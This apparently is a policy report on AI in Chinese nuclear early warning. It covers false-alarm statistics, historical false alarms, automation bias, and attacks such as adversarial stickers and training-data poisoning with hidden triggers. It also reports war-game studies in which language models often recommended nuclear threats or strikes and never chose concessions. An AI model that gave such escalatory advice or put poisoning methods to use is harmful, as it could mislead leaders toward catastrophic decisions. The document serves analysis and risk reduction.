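Only about 9 per cent of alarms would come from real attacks. Suppose the system ran for 10 million days. About 1,000 days would bring an attack, and the sensor would detect 990 of these. The other 9,999,000 days would be peaceful but would produce 9,999 false alarms. The table compares this result with three other arrangements over the same period.

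| Arrangement | Attacks detected, out of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| One sensor with a lower threshold | 999 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Two sensors that must agree, with 10% of false alarms repeated | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |

The second row shows what happens if a lower threshold raises detection to 99.9 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100 a day. The system catches nine more attacks but produces about 90,000 more false alarms.

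The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. A chance of 1 in 10,000 a day amounts to about 3.6 per cent a year, which is high for peacetime. At 1 in a million a day, only about one alarm in 1,000 from a single sensor would be real. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance at 1 in 100 a day, and the same alarm would have a 91 per cent chance of being real. Leaders are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm in a crisis, when it could do the most harm. The starting probability has to come from people's political judgement, or from other software that follows the news and troop movements, because no classifier can work it out from heat signals.

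The false-alarm rate in the example may be too low. Of the four events that American officers escalated in 1979 and 1980, one was a Soviet training launch and three were false alarms. Those three occurred in less than two years, compared with one in almost three years in the example.

### When two sensors share a mistake

Requiring confirmation from a second sensor is the standard remedy for false alarms, and the table shows how effective it can be. American designers paired infrared satellites with radars because the satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while the radars detect solid objects. Sunlight on a cloud can set off an infrared sensor, but the radar won't detect a missile there.

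The benefit shrinks quickly if the sensors' errors are linked. In the last row of the table, one sensor repeats only 10 per cent of the other's false alarms, yet half of the confirmed alarms are false. If it repeated only 1 per cent, about one confirmed alarm in eleven would still be false.

Satellite and radar systems could produce the same false alarm, most obviously if a single program cleans up both signals. Two separate models could also share a blind spot if their engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks. Or a satellite's detection could prompt the software to search one part of the sky with a lower radar threshold, so that ordinary radar noise looks like confirmation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, warns more broadly that errors from one flawed model could spread through connected systems,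 and that small errors at the edges could have large effects on what leaders see.

Engineers could reduce the link by giving each sensor its own software, training data and route to the command post. This would help a great deal, but requiring two sensors to agree still has drawbacks. The system in the example would miss 20 attacks in 1,000 instead of 10. Radar confirmation also arrives later than the satellite's detection, and a submarine attack leaves little time to wait for it.

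Proving that two sensors are independent is also very hard. If their false alarms coincide once in a million days, engineers would have to wait more than 2,700 years, on average, to observe one coincidence. They could estimate the rate from simulations and from studies of each component, but the estimate would leave out any failure they hadn't thought of.

### How people caught the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

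On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters, falsely showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Press reports blamed a training tape that somebody had loaded by mistake. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) instead attributes the false warning to software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers and somehow fed the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

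Officers exposed the error by checking the sensors directly. According to Forden and colleagues, the raw satellite data showed no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that radar crews were not seeing an attack either, and that low tension between the superpowers made people sceptical from the start.

On 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent test messages that gave the number of attacking missiles as zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Hart and Goldwater reported three signs that the warning was false: the sensors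 had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts received different numbers. The false warnings returned on 6 June, when NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with the sensor on a satellite, which was watching American missile fields at a shallow angle so that rockets would stand out against black space. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were exactly in line when the alarm sounded, and they think high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The computer reported five launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false, partly because he thought the United States would begin a war with far more than five missiles. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual, according to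 Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

Popular accounts often omit that the crew could see the picture from the satellite's sensors as well as the computer's assessment, and that the picture did not confirm a launch (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, also thinks people exaggerate the danger of that night. Alarms reached the Soviet General Staff fairly regularly, and he found no evidence that it was preparing to act on this one. At most, it would have gone as far as a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one.

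A better classifier might have prevented the 1983 alarm if its training data had included similar reflections. It would not have prevented the American alarms, because the sensors worked correctly and the false data entered the system later. Other software might have helped with those. For example, a program that compared the displays at the different command posts could have spotted the mismatch of June 1980 within seconds.

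In all three cases, people found the error because they could look at information that had not passed through the faulty component. An AI system that merges everything into one picture could remove this check. The remedy is to keep a direct feed from each sensor to the command post and instruct officers to compare these feeds with the merged picture. Strategic Air Command gave its duty officer much the same instruction after June 1980, but it had direct feeds only from the satellites and one type of radar, and received the rest of its data through NORAD.

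Direct feeds also help only people who can interpret them in the time available, and a learned model can make it harder to compare them with the system's warning. In 1980, officers could see that the numbers on the screen made no sense, but a model's score would give them less to examine. In SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on cyber policy, similarly says that the opacity of AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt its decisions in an emergency.

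Machine learning also makes the 1979 accident easier to repeat. Because real attacks are so scarce, engineers would have to train and test a warning model on large numbers of simulated ones, and again whenever they updated it. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East caused a similar accident by running its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The computer simulated an attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, and an army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

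The obvious precaution is to test on separate computers and to mark simulated data so that the live system rejects it. In 1981 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, judged that NORAD's changes should prevent a repeat of the 1979 error. The GAO later testified that the whole repair programme cost over $16 million. These measures deal with known failures, but Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, warned President Carter in 1980 that some unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert.

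### What a young Chinese network lacks

China's biggest disadvantage is probably a shortage of recordings of harmless events. Soviet satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground, while American satellites filtered theirs on board and sent down only about half a per cent. By 2000 the Russians had more than 15 years of experience and a database of natural phenomena that Forden and colleagues called enviable. A long record matters because some errors occur only under a rare combination of conditions. The 1983 reflection probably required a particular position of the sun, near the autumn equinox, and high clouds over one base. A network that has been running for a few years may not have recorded many such combinations. The amount of raw data China keeps is not public.

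A second satellite that watches the same missile field from a very different angle can catch this kind of error without any historical record. The Soviet Union apparently added one in 1984. The Pentagon believes China has five warning satellites. If so, China may already have this protection, provided that the satellites' positions and fields of view overlap in the right places. Unlike the Soviet Union, China can also study three decades of published work on other countries' mistakes.

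Gaps in coverage are more serious, because a leader cannot take the lack of a warning as evidence of peace if the sensor is not covering the right area. Russia had this problem in January 1995, when its radars detected a research rocket that Norway and NASA had launched to study the Northern Lights. On a low-resolution radar, its stages and nose cone seemed to separate at heights and speeds like those of an American Trident submarine missile. Its path could also have been that of a weapon meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

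During the 1995 alarm, Russian satellites monitoring the American land-based missile fields detected no launches, but Russia had no satellite coverage of the oceans from which other Tridents might have come. The alarm matters for AI because the rocket resembled a missile. Training an AI on more examples of ordinary rockets might not have helped it tell the difference, since this one was much larger than those Norway usually launched.

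No public document establishes how well China's satellites and radars together cover the waters where American submarines patrol.

Advance notice of launches can prevent some alarms, but only if it reaches the people and programs that need it. Norway had announced its 1995 launch, but according to Podvig, the alarm most likely happened because the notice never reached the radar operators. A Chinese system would need to receive foreign launch notices automatically without relying on them completely, because an attacker could announce a research flight as cover.

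Another proposal is for rivals to share their warning data. In 1998 the US Congressional Budget Office considered sending filtered data from American satellites to Moscow, at a cost of about $5 million over the first five years. Forden and colleagues identified the main weakness, which was that Russian leaders might not trust data from the country they suspected of attacking them. China would have the same doubts. Forden and colleagues also described an alternative in which each side would put video monitors at the other's missile fields. Video from these monitors would be somewhat harder to dismiss, but it would not cover submarines.

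Soviet officers also knew from experience that their equipment was unreliable, so they treated its warnings with skepticism. No false alarms are publicly known in China's case, so outsiders cannot check how Chinese crews would respond to one. The crews may still be prepared, since they may have had false alarms that were never made public.

### Fooling the system on purpose

Some Chinese analysts hope AI will make early warning more reliable, but others fear that an enemy could deceive the system. Alex Lewis Richter reviewed this debate for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. The writers he cites are mostly academics and military researchers. They discuss what could happen but do not report tests of a Chinese warning system.

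An enemy could deceive an early-warning system with physical objects. A missile can release decoys along with its warhead, so that a radar tracks more objects than there are weapons. The number matters, as it did to Petrov, because a few hundred missiles look more like a war and less like an accident than a few do. On the ground, dummy launchers or panels that change a real launcher's outline could mislead software that analyzes satellite images. If that software mistook dummies for real missiles leaving their bases, leaders would have another reason to believe the next alarm. Chen and Zhu's proposal to fool an enemy's recognition software relies on the same weakness.

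Civilian research has shown that a small change to an object can make an image classifier misidentify it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier mistook it for a different sign in all the still images they took in a controlled setting and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they recorded from a moving car.

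The experiment gives more reason to worry about AI that identifies launchers in images than about AI that detects launches. The team knew how the classifier worked internally, could touch the object and attacked only one kind of sensor. An enemy would seldom know a secret Chinese model that well, and could not put stickers on a rocket's flame. Engineers can also defend against such attacks by training a model on altered images or checking photographs against radar data. But this training works best against tricks the engineers anticipated, and a radar check helps only if the decoy does not reflect radar like the real launcher.

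The United States has little reason to fake a nuclear attack on China. It has much more reason to hide its forces from Chinese sensors, which could indirectly cause false alarms. If Chinese engineers fear that the system will miss disguised missiles, they may lower its alarm threshold to catch them. In the example above, lowering the threshold produced ten times as many false alarms.

Data poisoning corrupts a model before anyone uses it. An intruder might relabel recordings of harmless space launches as attacks, so that the finished model raises an alarm at the next launch. According to SIPRI, governments worry that corrupted training data could skew an AI system's results, and that nobody would notice because the system is opaque. Yuan reports that some Chinese analysts fear cyber manipulation could lead to pre-emptive nuclear use.

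Some Chinese writing uses the term more broadly. A 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, warned that an enemy could study how a model weighs information and then reveal or hide facts to lead it to a false conclusion. Part of this is ordinary deception of a finished model, which requires no access to the training data. Software that forecasts crises from news and social media is especially exposed, because anyone can publish a false story. Recordings from warning satellites should be much harder to reach, because they can stay on closed military networks.

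Engineers can guard against poisoning by recording where each piece of data came from, limiting who may change it, and testing the model on examples they have kept separate. But an attacker can design a flaw that appears only in response to a rare signal, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. Chinese analysts writing in the *Journal of Intelligence* in 2021 recommended more redundancy in information networks and a structure that is harder for outsiders to map. A backup model trained on the same corrupted data would not provide real redundancy.

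Forged video or audio could mislead leaders without affecting the warning system. A Chinese article on information security, also from 2021, described how someone might fake a recording of senior political or military leaders and leak it to another country's intelligence service. Shanahan raises the same danger and adds that language models could write disinformation designed to distort warning indicators. A terrorist group or a third country, unlike the US government, might want to provoke a war between China and the United States.

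A deepfake would do the most damage if it coincided with an ordinary false alarm. Suppose a forged recording of an American president ordering a strike convinced Chinese leaders that the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. If a single sensor then gave a false alarm, the calculated chance of a real attack would be 91 per cent. Without the recording, it would be 9 per cent after the same alarm.

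Intelligence services can refuse to treat a recording as evidence until they have traced its source, and governments can mark their official messages cryptographically. These measures work well for public statements, but they cannot show that a leaked private conversation never took place. A direct denial from Washington would prove little, since a government planning an attack would deny it too.

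If a cyberattack disables a sensor, the failure can itself look like the start of an attack. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology have argued that AI could help intruders paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that the victim would have no time to find out who was responsible. Spare sensors and communication links would make a total loss less likely, but leaders would still have to work out whether an enemy, a criminal or a broken cable had caused the remaining failures.

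### Waiting for confirmation

The most effective protection against false alarms may be a country's launch policy rather than its software. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union was safer because it did not rely on launching before the first warheads exploded. After an alarm, its leaders could prepare their forces and then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig's earlier article, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), explains that launch on warning leaves so little time that assessment and decision have to be almost automatic, with little or no chance to notice an error.

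China's traditional policy offers the same protection as long as its leaders keep to it. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force senior colonel quoted by SIPRI, has said China's nuclear reaction time is "within a few minutes". If he means the time to begin preparations, leaders can still wait to see whether anything explodes, but if he means the time to launch, they would have to trust the alarm.

A false alarm can be dangerous even if China's leaders wait. While they waited, Chinese units might begin moving launchers and attaching warheads, and American satellites could detect some of that activity. Officers in Washington would then have to judge whether it meant China was preparing to attack.

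## Would human officers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human officers caught the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. Chinese officers with an AI warning system would also need to catch false alarms, but they would have the software's ready-made answer in front of them. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag, which psychologists call automation bias. In one experiment, American officer cadets resisted an AI's wrong advice better than civilians did, but still sometimes followed it. No comparable test of Chinese officers appears to be public.

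### Trusting a machine too much, or too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong prompt, such as when an officer passes on the software's false alarm. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, an officer might overlook a real missile on a radar feed because the software had labelled it a space launch. An omission can also let a false alarm through. If officers rely on the software to point out when a satellite and a radar disagree, they may not notice a disagreement that it fails to flag.

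People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

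Time pressure and a heavy workload strengthen automation bias, because checking the machine takes time and attention. A good record strengthens it too. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked a machine a thousand times and found nothing wrong comes to see checking as wasted effort. In nuclear warning, the machine's record would consist almost entirely of space launches, missile tests and natural flashes, so officers could learn little from it about how the software handles a real attack or a rare reflection.

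Constant prompts can wear down a person's attention even when the machine has a poor record. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a radiotherapy machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. One of them restarted the machine several times during a real malfunction and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. A warning officer who dismisses false alarms every week could similarly dismiss a real alarm out of habit.

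Mistakes are harder to catch when software cannot explain its output, because an officer can only accept or reject the result as a whole. SIPRI warns that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

### What the experiments found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. The sample included about 1,000 urban adults in China, but the article doesn't report their results separately.

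Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave a first answer, received advice in most rounds, and could then change their answer. The researchers said the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also varied whether the advice was right.

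Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. People who were better at the task relied on the AI less. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

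The effects are modest, and switching was not always a mistake, since the AI's advice was sometimes right. The 20, 25 and 16 per cent therefore measure how much people relied on the AI, only part of which was automation bias.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

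The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI, were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the civilians switched.

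Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust. This figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 civilians played five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 rounds with advice in total, close to the 1,592 in their results. They therefore seem to have included people who agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to switch.

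The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but military training may not have caused it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The experiment did not test for errors of omission, and no lives depended on the answers.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

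The Patriot, an American air-defence system, is a well-documented case of soldiers failing to catch an automated system's mistakes in war. Its radar detects and identifies targets, and a computer control station manages missile launches. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer describes the system's operations as automated, with a human able to override them.

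During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units took part in 11 engagements. In nine, they successfully engaged ballistic missiles. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Crews who believed those labels had good reason to think waiting could get them or other soldiers killed.

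Automation bias was only part of the cause. In his 2017 report *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist with decades of experience with the system, described a complex mix of human and machine failures. Horowitz and Kahn also point to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the general in charge of air-defence artillery was worried about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation" and asked for a review. Hawley concluded, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

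CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system and concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently. Their doctrine, training and procedures can create or reduce automation bias, though accidents remain possible either way. The Rocket Force could therefore use good software badly, or compensate for some of the software's faults with good procedures.

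A nuclear warning officer would have more room to catch a mistake than a Patriot crew, because the officer would usually have minutes to decide instead of seconds, and would pass on an alarm instead of firing a missile. But the officer could never train against a real nuclear attack, whereas Patriot crews could at least train against real aircraft.

### Would Chinese distrust of AI help?

According to Yuan, Chinese analysts have little trust in AI for nuclear command, partly because they fear errors that nobody can predict or explain. If officers share this distrust, they should be less likely to accept a false alarm, but they might also ignore a real one.

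The earlier example of a single sensor, which produced 990 real alarms and 9,999 false ones over 10 million days, shows both effects. Suppose, using invented rates, that an officer who checks alarms properly rejects 90 per cent of the false ones but also 10 per cent of the real ones. A very distrustful officer rejects 99 per cent of the false alarms and half of the real ones.

| Officer's habit | Real alarms passed on | False alarms passed on | Share of passed alarms that are real |
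|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on everything | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Checks one alarm in ten and passes on the rest | 980 | 9,099 | 10% |
| Checks every alarm properly | 891 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Distrusts the machine | 495 | 100 | 83% |

An officer who checks only one alarm in ten barely improves on the sensor alone. The distrustful officer removes nearly all the false alarms but also dismisses 495 real attacks that the sensor detected.

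How much those misses matter depends on China's launch policy. If leaders plan to wait for a nuclear explosion before retaliating, a missed warning leaves them less time to prepare, but they will still learn of the attack from the explosion. Leaders who plan to launch on warning cannot accept a system that misses half of all attacks, so they will press officers to trust the machine more. A move to launch on warning would therefore weaken one of the main protections that distrust provides.

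The officers who would use the software may also not share this distrust. Yuan describes the views of analysts who write for journals and newspapers, not of officers on duty in a warning centre. Those officers might start with the same doubts but lose them after years of accurate routine results. If Probasco and colleagues are right that the PLA lacks confidence in its officers' judgement, officers could also find it harder to overrule software that their superiors bought to improve on that judgement.

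### Rank, commissars and combat experience

There is much less evidence on how Chinese command culture would affect these choices. The Washington Times (2025) summarises a study by Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army officer and former military attaché in Beijing. Wortzel notes that political commissars, who enforce the Communist Party's line in the ranks, have equal authority with commanders. He thinks this could slow decisions that involve AI, and he also mentions the PLA's limited combat experience. But he is writing about the speed of decisions across the whole military, not about whether officers would catch a machine's errors. Applying his points to nuclear warning is conjecture, as is any claim about deference to superiors.

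Deference to superiors could make automation bias worse. A junior officer who rejects an alarm implicitly contradicts the commanders who approved the system. He alone is responsible if the alarm was real, whereas if he passes on a false alarm, he has followed procedure and others share the responsibility. But deference could also reduce the bias if senior commanders tell their officers to distrust the software and reward them for questioning it.

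Shared command could provide a second check if the commander and the commissar examined different evidence. If they looked at the same screen, the commissar's approval would add no new information. Getting that approval would also take time, and time would be shortest in a submarine attack.

Chinese officers' limited combat experience may matter less for nuclear warning than for conventional war, because no officer in any country has detected a real nuclear attack. Combat does teach officers that first reports are often wrong, and Chinese officers have had fewer chances to learn this, though realistic exercises could teach much of it.

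### Four approvals of one mistake

Officers could approve every step of an alert without adding an independent check. For example, suppose that during a blockade of Taiwan, sunlight reflects off a high cloud over the western Pacific.

A program scores a flash 93 out of 100 for its resemblance to a missile launch and shows a satellite operator a cropped image with a red box around the bright spot. The operator has seen hundreds of these boxes, and nearly all were right. The spot looks bright to him too, so he presses "confirm".

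His confirmation prompts a radar to search that part of the sky with a lower threshold. The radar picks up some noise, and the program joins it to the flash to form a track. The radar officer sees a faint track labeled "satellite confirmed". He would normally dismiss a track this faint, but he approves it because of the label.

At a joint command post, an assessment officer sees a single symbol on a map, with a predicted impact near a missile base. The display lists two sensors and two human confirmations. She cannot open the original signals from her desk, so she approves the symbol after checking that it matches the list.

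A language model then drafts a briefing stating that a satellite and a radar have detected a missile and that three officers have confirmed it. Another program has forecast from the week's news that an American attack is likely. A general compares the briefing with the forecast, and the two seem to agree, so he signs the briefing and sends it to the leaders.

A government could truthfully claim that humans had controlled every step, even though the whole case rested on one flash of sunlight and each officer treated the earlier approvals as new evidence. If each of the four officers independently had a 90 per cent chance of catching the error, all four would miss it once in 10,000 times, but if the last three follow the first, the error gets through one time in ten.

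Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events, and that a real crisis may leave no time to ask. He wants US national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. In the example, disclosure would help only if the leaders were also told that all four approvals depended on the same signal.

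### Keeping the human check independent

Training is the most obvious remedy, and the West Point results give some reason to think it works. But in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with almost none, so an introductory course could make cautious officers overconfident. Training also can't make up for a bad display. CSET found that the design of a system's interface contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

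Officers would probably learn most from exercises in which the software is sometimes wrong, because they learn to stop checking a machine that never fails in training. Instructors would have to keep these exercises off the live system to avoid a repeat of 1979, when NORAD's warning computers displayed a simulated Soviet missile attack as a real one.

Another remedy is to show officers how uncertain the software's assessments are. The cadets relied less on an adviser that was still in testing, which suggests that some people use information about reliability. But a score of 93 out of 100 can mislead, because an officer may read it as a 93 per cent chance of attack. In the earlier single-sensor example, the chance that an alarm was real was only 9 per cent. Telling officers how many past signals with a similar score were harmless would be more useful, though a new network may not have enough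 recordings to do this well. Longer explanations do not always help. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

The most promising remedy is to have officers assess the evidence before they see the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. The two aircraft experiments cannot show how much a separate first assessment helps, because every participant gave an answer before receiving advice. Some participants still abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, so a first assessment is not enough by itself. Officers could also become attached to a wrong first answer and reject a correct warning.

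A separate assessment takes time, but two teams could work in parallel. One would use the AI, while the other would examine direct feeds from satellites and radars without seeing the AI's result or the first team's conclusion. This would require more trained officers. If the teams disagreed, the command post should report the disagreement to the leaders instead of merging the two views into one score. Leaders who planned to wait for confirmation could easily use that information, but those who planned to launch on warning would have to decide which team to believe, possibly within five minutes.

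## Would advice from language models make escalation more likely?

An AI warning system helps officers judge whether an attack is under way, but an officer could also ask a language model how to respond. In simulated crises, language models have often recommended nuclear threats and sometimes nuclear strikes. However, the same model can avoid nuclear weapons almost entirely in one experiment and launch them nearly every time in another. The main experiments also measured only what models choose, so they don't show whether a model's advice would change people's decisions.

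### What the Chinese military has done with language models

In January 2024, Newsday reported on a paper from the PLA's Information Engineering University. The researchers had tested a military AI system with two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark. They asked Ernie Bot to write simulated plans for Libyan troops responding to an American attack. Baidu's shares fell by more than 11.5 per cent in a day. The company denied working with the university and said that any model the researchers used would have been the public version. According to Verdict, the South China Morning Post, which broke the story, had suggested a physical link between the military system and Ernie Bot but later corrected this. The researchers therefore seem to have queried publicly available chatbots.

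The evidence on DeepSeek is more recent and concerns purchasing. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation report, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the total, since the procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

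The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a cluster of uncrewed vehicles. PLA experts want to go further and build DeepSeek into the whole chain of command, communications and intelligence. Cheung and Lau report that some pilot projects have begun.

No public evidence shows that China uses language models in nuclear decisions. They would most likely enter those decisions through a planning tool that a joint command post had adopted for conventional operations.

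### The first experiments

Later researchers still build on two experiments from 2024, although the models tested are now obsolete. In the first, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at the start, none had calmed the crisis by the end, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. The models rarely used nuclear weapons.

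In the second study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that they changed their answers when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show how either group would have handled a nuclear decision.

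*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) made a similar comparison between people and six newer models, including Qwen. In the choices it lists for the American side of a simulation about Taiwan, the human players sent a ship through the Taiwan Strait, while Qwen held military exercises with allies. Both also proposed a diplomatic summit, and neither set of choices was close to war.

### Payne's nuclear crises

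Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied nuclear decisions directly. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

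In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes short of an all-out exchange. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening strategic strikes. The first figure may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used. Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above tactical use, so a side that only made the threat would also count as having crossed the lower threshold.

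All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, according to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. In some footnotes, however, he describes these as GPT-5.2's own choices.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or strike, the opponent reduced its own escalation only 25 per cent of the time.

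GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. With one, it always crossed the threshold and won 75 per cent of the time. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other features of those scenarios.

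A missile warning also gives leaders a deadline, so this result is relevant to launch on warning. But a model that was behind in Payne's games would lose when time ran out, whereas Chinese leaders who were confident that enough of their mobile missiles would survive could let the deadline pass and still retaliate.

The rules of the game also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A concession would usually have cost territory, so the lack of concessions is less surprising than Payne suggests. Still, the rules did not force the models to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert.

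### Tests of Chinese models

Payne tested only American models, while Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, included four Chinese ones. They used 76 escalation scenarios, each describing a crisis, and asked the models what a named nuclear-armed country should do. The models chose one of five answers: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked every model each version of every question five times and shuffled the order of the answers. They collected about 380,000 responses, including answers to questions on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

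The first four models in the table are Chinese. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use, all countries | Nuclear threat or use, advising China | Nuclear use only, all countries | Questions with five identical answers | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3 | 18.8 | 0.8 | 25 | 42 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3 | 6.4 | 0.7 | 49 | 17 |
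| GLM-4.7 | 22.9 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 31 | 34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.5 | 13.5 | 0.9 | 37 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 0 | 47 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 72 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1 | 11.8 | under 0.1 | 47 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7 | 10.7 | 0.7 | 36 | 20 |

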